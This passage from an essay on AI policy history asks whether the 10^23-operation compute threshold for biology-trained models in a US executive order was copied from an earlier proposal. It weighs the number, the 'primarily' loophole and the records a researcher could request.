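Even a letter that proposed 10^23 before the order came out would be only limited evidence of influence, because people often set computing thresholds at powers of ten. Suppose officials working alone would have picked 10^22, 10^23 or 10^24 with equal probability. They would then have matched the letter by chance a third of the time. If they were certain to use 10^23 when following the letter, the match would have a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (1/3) = 3. A match on an unusual figure such as 4 × 10^23 would be much stronger evidence.

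The word "primarily" may be a better clue to the text's source than the number. Epoch AI pointed out that the word left a gap, because a developer could include every known protein sequence in a large language model's training data and, as long as most of the data was ordinary text, remain subject only to the higher threshold. Galactica-120B, a language model trained partly on biological databases, had already used more than 10^23 operations without being subject to the lower one. If an earlier proposal from RAND, a company or an academic had the same gap, that would be stronger evidence that officials copied from it than a shared number alone.

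The most useful records would be a draft with a different number, or the list of models that officials consulted, if they had one. The president's own papers stay closed until 2030. However, the order told the Commerce Department to update the definition, and staff there may well have asked the White House where 10^23 came from. A researcher can request any such emails from Commerce now.
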